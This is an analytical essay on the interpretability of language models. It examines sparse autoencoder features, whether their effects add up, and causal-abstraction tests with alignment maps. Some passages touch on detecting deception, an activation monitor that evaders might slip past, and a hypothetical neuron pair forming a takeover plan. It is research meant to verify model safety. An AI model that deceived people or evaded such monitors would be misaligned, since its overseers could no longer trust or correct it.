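A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the solution is to divide a network's representations into independent features, because there are far fewer features to understand than combinations of them. For example, thirty features that can each be present or absent have more than a billion combinations.

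We can set the argument out as follows:

1. A network's activations decompose into features.
2. Each feature means the same thing in every context.
3. The effects of features on behaviour combine by a simple rule.
4. Anyone who knows the features and the rule can therefore explain what the network does with inputs that nobody has examined.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the first premise decomposability, and value it because it lets us reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". Neither paper presents the argument in these steps, but the conclusion needs all three premises. If "black" contributed something different before every noun, or if its effect depended on the other words in an irregular way, we would have to study each combination separately.

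Olah uses four colours and four shapes to illustrate different ways a network could represent combinations of features. It could use 16 neurons, one for each combination, or eight, one for each colour and each shape. It could also use only four, with an arbitrary on-off pattern for each combination. Only the code with eight neurons lets us understand a red square by understanding red and square. But like a sum of word vectors, this code cannot distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square.

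In the code with 16 neurons, a linear probe can detect red by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red shapes. Olah points out that the network still has no feature for red, so a successful probe does not establish the first premise.

Elhage and colleagues are interested in this programme largely because of its relevance to safety. They would like, for example, to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Someone who could list all of a model's features could make claims about all of them, and might also discover dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues think a safe model could still have a feature for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. The safety claim would therefore have to be subtler, e.g. that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected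 features that carry out a task. The claim would also have to hold for inputs unlike the training data.

### Whether activations decompose into features

An SAE can only add its dictionary vectors, so its output is a sum of features whatever the network is like, and a dictionary with an entry for every input would make that sum exact. That activations can be written as sums of SAE features is therefore not a finding about the network. It is an empirical question whether a dictionary of limited size can reconstruct new activations accurately with few features active at a time, and whether its features are units the network itself uses.

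Elhage and colleagues could check the second claim in their experiments because they had created the features, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's true features. They trained small networks to store, for instance, five features in two numbers. When several features were often present at once, a network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. When features were usually absent, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, which they call superposition.

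Several signs suggest that SAEs do not simply uncover a fixed set of basic parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists feature splitting and instability across random seeds among the known failings of SAEs. This instability means that a dictionary depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that SAE features are not atomic, so what looks like a basic part may itself be a combination.

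*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of "Starbucks". An SAE can give the word its own feature, which hides any connection with stars or coffee. It can instead activate separate features for stars and coffee, but then it cannot distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. Linguists face the same choice with idioms such as "kick the bucket".

PolySAE offers a third option by adding terms for pairs and triples of features. With two features, the main terms are

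x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₁f₂d₁₂.

The vector d₁₂ contributes only when both features are active, so it can represent whatever "Starbucks" has beyond stars and coffee. If every pair could have any vector, the vectors would form another lookup table, with about 134 million entries for the 16,384 features in the experiments. Koromilas and colleagues prevent this by building every pair's vector from a small number of shared directions, typically 64.

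The comparison between PolySAE and ordinary SAEs covered 12 settings, using four language models with up to about two billion parameters. In one test, a classifier had to identify a property of a text, such as its topic or language, from a single feature. The average F1 score was about 66 out of 100 with ordinary SAEs and 75 with PolySAE. But the reconstruction error fell in only three of the 12 settings. If the activations contained interactions that an ordinary SAE could not express, PolySAE's extra terms should have reduced the error more often. They seem to have changed which features the SAE learned. That may well be useful, but it does not show that the network composes "Starbucks" from "star" and "coffee".

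Koromilas and colleagues also point out that the strength of an interaction barely correlates with how often the two features occur together (0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlates strongly (0.82). The second figure is unsurprising, since covariance measures how features occur together. Their steering experiment does not directly test the interactions either. Steering means changing a model's activations during its computation to influence its output. For Canada and oil, they added the vectors of the two separate features but not the vector for the pair, and the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone". For 21 of 27 such concepts, the model ranked the intended word higher with PolySAE's vectors than with an ordinary SAE's, which is evidence that PolySAE had learned better single features.

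### Neurons or directions

If the units are neurons, researchers don't have to choose the directions. A neuron is one entry in a vector, and the network applies a non-linear function to each entry separately. Elhage and colleagues explain that this function gives the individual entries a special status. Without it, rotating the vector and undoing the rotation in the next layer would change the entries but not the output, so there would be no reason to study those entries in particular. If the function replaces negative entries with zero, for example, the rotation would generally change the output even if the next layer undid it.

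Many researchers gave up on neurons as units because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). A well-known neuron in an early image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V-shaped contour, which fox faces and some flames also have. A neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", which Cammarata regards as offshoots of one original meaning.

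In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts the new figure at about 70%, from a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable and should not be read as a jump from one to the other.

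Researchers who study neurons don't choose which directions to interpret, but they still choose the labels, and a broad enough label covers any set of responses. We can call "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" a single meaning or a list of three. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. A label is informative only if it excludes some inputs. "Pointed shapes" excludes some, because the neuron in the image model does not respond to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. The 90% would mean more if independent people could use the labels to predict how strongly each neuron responds to new inputs.

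### Whether a feature means the same in every context

Researchers usually label SAE features automatically. A second language model reads a sample of texts that activate a feature and proposes a description. Researchers can then check how well the description predicts the feature's activation on other texts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined several feature labels for Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs have about 32,000 features in each of 32 layers.

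One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as its label suggests. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened it, the drink the model named as its favourite changed from a margarita to coffee.

A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff" and therefore also to "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but wrote about a casket when they suppressed the feature.

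This feature does not refute the second premise, because "the letters *coff*" describes its behaviour in both cases, and that meaning is the same whether the text is about a café or a funeral. The label was wrong because "coffee" and "coff" fit many of the same texts, much as different polynomials can fit the same list of numerals. Another feature that Ronge and colleagues tested was labelled as responding to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it also responded to "exposure" in photography. A different label would fit that feature better too.

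We can make the second premise true of any feature by defining the feature's meaning as the full list of contexts that activate it. That meaning never changes, but it can't predict whether the feature will activate in contexts not yet on the list. The premise has content if a short label, chosen in advance, predicts the feature's activity in new contexts. Ronge and colleagues tested too few features to say how often labels fail in this way, and they do not claim that their examples are representative. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a reason for concern in safety-critical uses.

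Bolik and colleagues tested more systematically whether features stay active when the context changes. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the SAE features active at "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should stay active in "This is a yellow shovel", with features for yellow added. They built 200 such series, adding up to five adjectives to each noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of a noun's original features were no longer active at the noun. This share grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer.

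They considered several explanations:

- A more specific feature, say for yellow tools, might replace a general one. But SAEs designed to avoid such replacements showed similar trends.
- The adjective might disturb the noun's features because their directions overlap. Bolik and colleagues think that this is unlikely to account for the size and pattern of the losses.
- The model might have used the features already. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, usually at the noun itself. This leaves many losses unexplained, especially in the early and late layers.

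When Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial vectors made from known features, sufficiently large ones passed a similar test, so the failure is not inherent to SAEs. The percentages for real models may also exaggerate the problem, because weakly and strongly active features count equally and some of the lost features may have had nothing to do with shovels. For instance, a feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The shovel experiment does refute the simple view that a phrase's active features are those of its words combined, but it does not show whether the features that identify a shovel as a shovel are among those that disappear.

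Other features may have no meaning that a label could describe. *Relational Composition* (2024) observes that binding IDs, the abstract markers that may link Ann with pie, refer to information without describing it. A feature for such an ID would have no interpretation in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. Someone who interprets features by reading the texts that activate them might dismiss it as noise, even though the model could not track who loves what without it.

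### Measuring whether effects add up

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested the third premise. They removed SAE features from a model's activations, individually and in combination, and measured how well a sum of separate effects explained the change in behaviour.

Suppose an activation contains two features, A and B, and we want to explain how strongly the model prefers the correct next word. We run the rest of the model with neither feature, with each one alone, and with both, and measure this preference each time. We then fit the four scores as closely as possible with the sum of a constant, a fixed effect of A if A is present, and a fixed effect of B if B is present. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the scores that this sum leaves unexplained.

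| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Additivity residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B reinforce each other | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Only the combination has an effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Each cancels the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the best formula gives −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Each value is off by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. The variance of the four scores is 3.5, and 0.25 divided by 3.5 is about 0.07.

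The second row also shows that a low residual doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Someone who measured A and B only separately would predict 2 + 1 = 3 for the combination, but the score is 5. The residual is low because the formula was fitted to all four scores, including the one for the combination. In the third row, neither feature has any effect without the other, but the best formula still accounts for two thirds of the variation.

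Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), giving 18 settings. The behaviours included making a verb agree with its subject, recalling a fact and comparing numbers. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features and ran the model with 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. They fitted the formula to 256 of these subsets and tested it on the other 128. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.

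The median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, depending on the setting, so separate effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variation. These figures come from one fairly late layer in each model. Effects in early layers were less additive. For factual recall in Llama, for example, the residual was 0.28 in layer 8 and 0.09 in layer 27.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if the effects of its features are not additive. In a comparison of six SAEs for the same layer of a smaller model, the additivity residual predicted errors about combinations of features, but the reconstruction error was of little use for predicting them. Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error therefore does not select for one that satisfies the third premise.

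### Rotated features as a control

The low residuals might have nothing to do with the features. If the later layers responded linearly to these changes, the effects would add up however we divided the activation into parts. Smooth functions are nearly linear over short distances, so the effects of small enough changes would look nearly additive. Consistent with this, when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

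They therefore repeated the experiment with arbitrary parts. Each of these is a mixture of the original contributions. With three contributions u, v and w, for example, we could use the mixtures

(−u + 2v + 2w)/3, (2u − v + 2w)/3 and (2u + 2v − w)/3.

They have the same sum as u, v and w, and we can recover u, v and w from them. The transformation is a rotation that leaves the sum unchanged. Ma and colleagues applied eight random rotations of this kind to the 16 contributions for each prompt.

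Replacing the SAE features with rotated mixtures of them is the right control for triviality because it changes only how we divide the activation. The mixtures contain the same information as the features, and the same later layers process them. If we remove each part with probability one half, the changes to the activation also have the same average, half the total, and the same spread in every direction. If the mixtures were just as additive as the features, additivity would be a property of the later layers, and the SAE's features would be one arbitrary recoding among many.

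The SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 settings, though the difference varied widely. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts for which the SAE features did better than the median rotation.

| Setting | SAE features | Rotated features | Prompts where SAE did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
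| Llama, choosing a pronoun | 0.1089 | 0.1488 | 87% |
| Gemma, identifying the indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

Random mixtures already explained more than 80% of the variation in every setting. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the evidence for the SAE is the rise in explained variation from 88% with random mixtures to 98% with its features. The 98% would mean little on its own. When Mistral compares numbers, the SAE's features are effectively no better than random mixtures.

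The rotations do not control for the relative sizes of the contributions. SAE contributions may be very unequal, and a rotation tends to even them out. If one large contribution determines the behaviour, there are only two outcomes, depending on whether it is present or absent, and an additive formula fits any two outcomes exactly. A rotation spreads that contribution over all 16 parts and produces many intermediate amounts, so any nonlinearity in the model's response looks like an interaction. The SAE may deserve credit for isolating the important direction, but testing this would require comparing it with arbitrary parts of equally unequal size.

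### Adding pairs of features

The next simplest rule adds a term for each pair of features, like the product f₁f₂ in PolySAE, which gives 120 pairs for 16 features. Ma and colleagues measured how well each rule ranks unseen subsets by their effect, using a correlation they call rank fidelity. Averaged over the 18 settings, rank fidelity rose from 0.978 with separate effects to 0.996 with pairs, and it improved in every setting. Having more terms doesn't fully explain the improvement, because 120 randomly chosen triples did worse than the pairs in all 18 settings.

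Pairs made a larger difference in a steering experiment, where Ma and colleagues added features to the model instead of removing active ones. They used 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and scored 1,024 combinations by the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions.

| Formula | Additivity residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
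| Separate effects and pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

The effects of single directions explained only about a third of the variation here. One reason may be that a multiple-choice answer changes only when one option overtakes another, so several small pushes can have no effect on the answer until one more changes it. The gain from pairs varied by subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law, and it fell slightly for three other subjects.

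The argument about unexamined inputs requires predictions for new prompts. The main limitation of this evidence is that Ma and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each prompt. A feature could strengthen the correct answer on one prompt and weaken it on the next, and both residuals could still be zero. The steering experiment used one formula for all 1,400 questions, but tested it on those same questions. These experiments therefore tested new combinations of features on familiar prompts.

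Including pairs also means there is far more to check. An SAE with 32,000 features has more than 500 million pairs and more than five trillion triples. Few of these will ever matter, but a survey would have to identify the ones that do. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that looks harmless but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An average over random subsets of 16 features is unlikely to reveal such a pair. Even if the test included the pair, a rare and dangerous effect could account for only a tiny part of the variation.

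### What partial success permits

To rule out a dangerous behaviour, a survey of features would also need to be complete. Ronge and colleagues report that the largest SAE in a 2024 study by Anthropic had about 34 million features, and that the company's researchers believed a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger. Given this and the evidence on context and interactions, the absence of a suspicious feature from today's lists is weak evidence that a model will not misbehave.

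*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A group at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaviour and newer models' tendency to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change of priorities is therefore not in itself evidence against the argument for explaining models by their features.

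The two main uses that Lindsey describes depend less on that argument. People investigating a particular incident want to find out what the model was representing when it acted and what drove its decision. They need to know what the relevant features did on that occasion, and they can rerun the model with some of those features changed. It does not matter if the same features behave differently elsewhere or if their list of features leaves out thousands of others.

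A monitor that inspects activations while a model is in use also needs neither a complete list nor a rule for combining effects. But it depends on the second premise, at least for the features it watches. A feature like the one for "coff" would raise false alarms, and a feature that switches off when someone adds an adjective would miss real cases. One can measure both kinds of error on labelled examples before relying on the monitor, though people trying to evade it may find contexts the examples did not include.

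## Causal tests of compositional explanations

A list of sentence meanings and a compositional theory can give the same meanings to the same sentences, so we need evidence about causes to decide which describes a speaker or a network. In *Reply*, Gareth Evans (1981) proposed such tests for speakers of a very small language. Researchers can test a neural network more directly, because they can change any part of its internal state and rerun it. But the results depend on how the researchers match parts of the network with parts of the explanation, and without limits on the matching, almost any explanation passes the test.

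### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans's language has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence consists of a predicate and a name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" stands for John and "F" means bald, "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so asking speakers what the sentences mean will not reveal which theory they use.

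In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine raised a general problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many sets of rules fit the same behaviour. If speakers cannot state any of these rules, it is unclear what it means for them to be guided by one set rather than another.

Evans answered that tacit knowledge of a theory consists of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. A speaker who uses the list has 100 separate dispositions. A speaker who uses the short theory has one for each word, which affects every sentence containing that word. The difference shows in how the two speakers learn and lose sentences:

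- Suppose both learn a new name, "k", from the sentences "Fk" and "Gk". The speaker with the short theory can then understand the other eight sentences about k, while the speaker with the list has to learn them one at a time.
- Suppose an injury leaves both unable to understand "Fa", though they still understand "Fb". The speaker with the short theory must have lost "a", and so won't understand "Ga" either. The speaker with the list may have lost only "Fa".

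Losing all ten sentences that contain "a" at once is weaker evidence of a shared state than it seems. A speaker could store 100 separate entries sorted by name, and a single injury could destroy all ten entries for "a". Changing what the speaker understands would be more informative than destroying it. If one small change makes the speaker take "Fa" to mean that Harry, rather than John, is bald, and the other nine sentences about John also switch to Harry, the ten sentences probably depend on a single state.

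Evans did not need speakers to have beliefs about axioms, but Crispin Wright (1986) describes a view on which speakers believe what the axioms state, mostly without realising it. According to *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Wright also raised three criticisms of Evans's account, which Martin Davies answered. Davies's refinement of the account, the mirror constraint, requires the structure of a theory of meaning to match the structure of the causes behind a speaker's abilities. If ten sentences depend on one axiom in the theory, the speaker's understanding of them must depend on a common cause.

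### Tacit knowledge in language models

In 1990 Davies set out three conditions for attributing tacit knowledge of a rule to a neural network. First, the network's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, all the input-output pairs that share a pattern must depend on a common causal factor. Third, the inputs in those pairs must share a physical property that triggers this factor. Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition, because "coffee" produces different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee".

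In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can meet a weaker version of the third condition. Similar inputs have nearby vectors, which may be enough to send them through the same processing. The main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's answers to paraphrased questions about the tower's location, but left most unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit aimed at one should not have changed the others. Budding takes this as an answer to Quine, since interventions can distinguish systems that behave identically.

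Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and some affected other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places worked about as well as editing where Meng's method had located the fact. Changing an answer by editing a layer therefore does not show that the model stores the answer there.

These experiments also differ from Evans's in that they test paraphrases, which all express the same fact, whereas "Fa" and "Ga" express different facts about John. A model with a separate entry for every fact would pass Meng's test, just as a speaker with 100 axioms could recognise several ways of asking whether John is bald. To find a common cause for "Eiffel Tower", one would have to change a single state and check whether the model's answers about the tower's location, height and architect all switch to those of another building.

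### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. A standard example is a task with four objects, which can be solved by checking whether the first pair is equal, whether the second pair is equal, and whether the two answers match. A network could follow these steps or reach the final answer in some other way.

An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's state on one input with the corresponding part of its state on another. Suppose the inputs are AABC and DEFF. The table shows what the three-step algorithm does with each, and what it does with AABC when we replace its first answer with the one for DEFF.

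| | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Do the answers match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABC | yes | no | no |
| DEFF | no | yes | no |
| AABC, with the first answer from DEFF | no | no | yes |

The final answer is "no" for both inputs but "yes" after the replacement. To test a network, researchers run it on DEFF, copy the part of its state thought to hold the first answer, and insert it while the network processes AABC. The network should now answer "yes". The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which it gives the same output as the algorithm. If the outputs match for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

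The network need not store the first answer in a single neuron. Let L be 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 if not, define R the same way for the second pair, and suppose two neurons contain L + R and L − R. Their values are (1, 1) for AABC and (1, −1) for DEFF. Copying the first neuron's value from DEFF to AABC changes nothing, and copying the second neuron's value gives (1, −1), for which the final answer is still "no". But L is half the sum of the two values, and R is half their difference. If we convert the values for AABC to (L, R), replace L with its value for DEFF, which is 0, and convert back, we get (0, 0), for which the answer is "yes".

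The conversion is called an alignment map, and it must be reversible so that we can return to the network's own activations after the replacement. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that an earlier study of this task found no suitable sets of neurons, but that rotating a layer's vectors was enough to reveal the variables. Distributed alignment search, the method used to get this result, trains the map so that the network matches the algorithm under intervention.

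Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that shows what a more flexible map can do. The circuit computes L, and it computes the final answer directly from the four objects. It never computes R, but L and the final answer together determine R, so a map can convert them to L and R. For AABC, the circuit's state is "L is yes, the answer is no", which the map converts to "L is yes, R is no". If we replace L with "no" and convert back, we get "L is no, the answer is yes".

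The circuit passes this and every other interchange test because the map compares L with R and writes the result into the state, so it is reasonable to doubt that the circuit follows the three-step algorithm.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any alignment map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

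1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could put them in a list, as one can with finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. From every layer, the network can produce every possible output. For each output, some state of the layer must make it strictly more probable than all the others.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
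5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove the second assumption for transformers with random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove it for trained ones. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

We illustrate the proof with a single layer and the algorithm for comparing pairs. We choose a map under which each coordinate has a different value for every input. This is possible because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. We assign one coordinate to L and another to R.

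Without an intervention, converting back simply undoes the map. The network behaves as usual and agrees with the algorithm, because both solve the task.

An interchange intervention combines coordinates from different inputs, for example the coordinate for L from DEFF and all the others from AABC. No ordinary input produces this combination, so we can choose which state it converts back to. The algorithm outputs "yes" for this combination, so we choose a state from which the rest of the network also outputs "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Slightly different states give the same output, so there are uncountably many suitable states, and we can use a different one for every combination. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

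The chosen states may be unrelated to L or R. The map in effect stores the algorithm's output for every possible intervention, much as Westerståhl's composition function looks up the meaning of every phrase.

This creates what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, as in the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues describe, but if they allow all maps, every algorithm passes the causal test.

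### Experiments with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps for the equality task on small three-layer networks. They compared three kinds of map. The simplest only selects neurons, the second rotates the vectors, and the third is a non-linear, reversible neural network.

Accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps, but dropped sharply in the third layer with rotations. The rotation result alone might suggest that the network no longer stores the answers for the two pairs separately in that layer, so a conclusion about where the network stores its intermediate answers can depend on the kind of map.

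The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. Such a network does not solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to it, and the map must have supplied most of the missing computation. Training did not always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step, all three kinds of map stayed at about 50% accuracy. The theorem gives reason to expect that a suitable map exists, but further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were not powerful enough to represent it.

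The second task was indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The answer is B if the order is ABAB and A if it is ABBA.

Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models that is available at many stages of training. They used models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of all sizes when their weights were still random. The two smallest models aligned less well after training than before it.

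For the largest model, which starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, they also varied the complexity of the map. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training and even before it, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

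These comparisons with untrained models are a useful control, like the rotated features in the tests of additivity. If a map aligns an algorithm with a random network just as well as with a trained one, a perfect score shows nothing about what the network has learned. By this standard, the linear map is informative about the largest model, but the eight-layer map is not. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear representations, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model itself, so even these maps may be learning part of the task.

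In one experiment, the complex maps had low accuracy when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than about the order in which names occur.

### Comparison with Zadrozny's theorem

The construction resembles Zadrozny's at almost every step.

| | Zadrozny | Sutter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A grammar and any assignment of meanings | A network and any algorithm for the task it solves |
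| What the proof recodes | The meanings | The network's states |
| What stays fixed | The expressions and how they combine | The network's weights and its answers to ordinary inputs |
| How the original is recovered | By looking up an entry in the new meaning | By reversing the map |
| First step | Give every expression a different meaning | Give every input a different value in every coordinate |
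| Second step | List the result of every combination of expressions | Choose a state for every combination of coordinates |
| A restriction that excludes the construction | Simple composition functions | Simple alignment maps |

Both constructions also fail to cover new cases. Zadrozny's tables need new entries for every new word, and an alignment map that has memorised combinations of names fails when the names change.

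The analogy between Zadrozny's theorem and causal abstraction is imperfect. The theorem holds for any meanings, whereas causal abstraction requires the network to give the same answers as the algorithm. Causal abstraction therefore still rules out algorithms whose answers differ from the network's, but the choice among the remaining algorithms becomes trivial.

An alignment map changes what counts as a part of the network's state, whereas Zadrozny leaves the division of an expression into parts unchanged. In this respect the theorem about alignment maps is closer to Janssen's, which replaces the grammar. When Geiger and colleagues compare their result with work on compositionality, they mention Janssen and van Benthem but not Zadrozny.

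Finally, an interchange intervention can put the network into a state that ordinary inputs may never produce, and the map must correctly predict what the network does there. Zadrozny's construction can't be tested this way, because its tables only rearrange meanings we already had. But this advantage is small if all maps are permitted, because building the map in the proof requires knowing beforehand which states lead to which outputs.

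### Rocks, automata and networks

Philosophers worried about arbitrary mappings long before anyone trained an alignment map. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that even an ordinary object such as a rock implements a simple automaton. A rock passes through slightly different physical states over time. If the automaton goes from state A to state B and back to A, we can label the rock's first and third states A and its second state B. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. If any such labelling is enough for an object to perform a computation, then performing a certain computation does not distinguish brains from ordinary objects.

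Geiger and colleagues point out that these arguments treat each state of the automaton as a single unit and place very few conditions on the mapping. The philosopher David Chalmers responded in the 1990s with combinatorial state automata, whose states have several components. To implement one, an object must have a separate part for each component, and the causal relations among the parts must match those in the automaton. The labelling of the rock does not meet this condition, since it covers only the sequence of states the rock went through.

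Alignment maps can satisfy these stricter demands because they give each variable its own coordinate, which lets us change one variable without changing the others. For this reason Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle. The theorem does not apply if the parts of a network must be neurons or sets of neurons, but that requirement would also exclude the trained networks in which a simple rotation revealed the answers for the two pairs.

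Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept this definition even if the class contains every map, rather than making it stricter to avoid triviality. Someone who had the map could make the network do whatever the algorithm does under any intervention. If explaining a system means knowing how to control it and what it would do under different conditions, then having the map is enough to explain the network.

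To exclude the strange maps, they consider requiring the variables to correspond to natural properties, or starting with an independent theory of what the network's states represent. An account of explanation based purely on interventions could not supply either one. They also compare the theorem with results that people usually welcome, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. These results also put no limits on how the internal structure corresponds to the model.

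Still, they think that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. This resembles Westerståhl's attitude to compositional recodings.

### Spurious features under linear maps

Linear alignment maps can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Sutter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the problem does not arise if the maps must be linear, and their proof does not work under that restriction. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier paper, shows that the restriction is not enough. It uses a deliberately absurd grammar rule, in which verbs are singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. No competent model of English follows this rule, so a linear map should find no variable for it.

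A small example shows how a linear map can find one anyway. Suppose a model's state contains two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. The second, n, makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both take a singular verb. Now use the linear map

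(g, n) → (g + n, g).

"The man" becomes (−2, −1) and "the woman" becomes (0, 1). If we copy the first coordinate from "the woman" to "the man", we get (0, −1), which converts back to g = −1 and n = 1. The model now gives "the man are" a higher probability than "the man is". Copying the first coordinate from "the man" to "the woman" keeps the verb singular, as the absurd rule requires.

The map uses a difference in gender to move the state in a direction that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another direction controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* similarly warns that the effect of an intervention may reflect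 the intervention procedure itself.

Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the whole vector and then apply an arbitrary linear map to two coordinates. The absurd grammatical rule passed the causal test in Pythia 1B, even though the model does not follow it on ordinary inputs.

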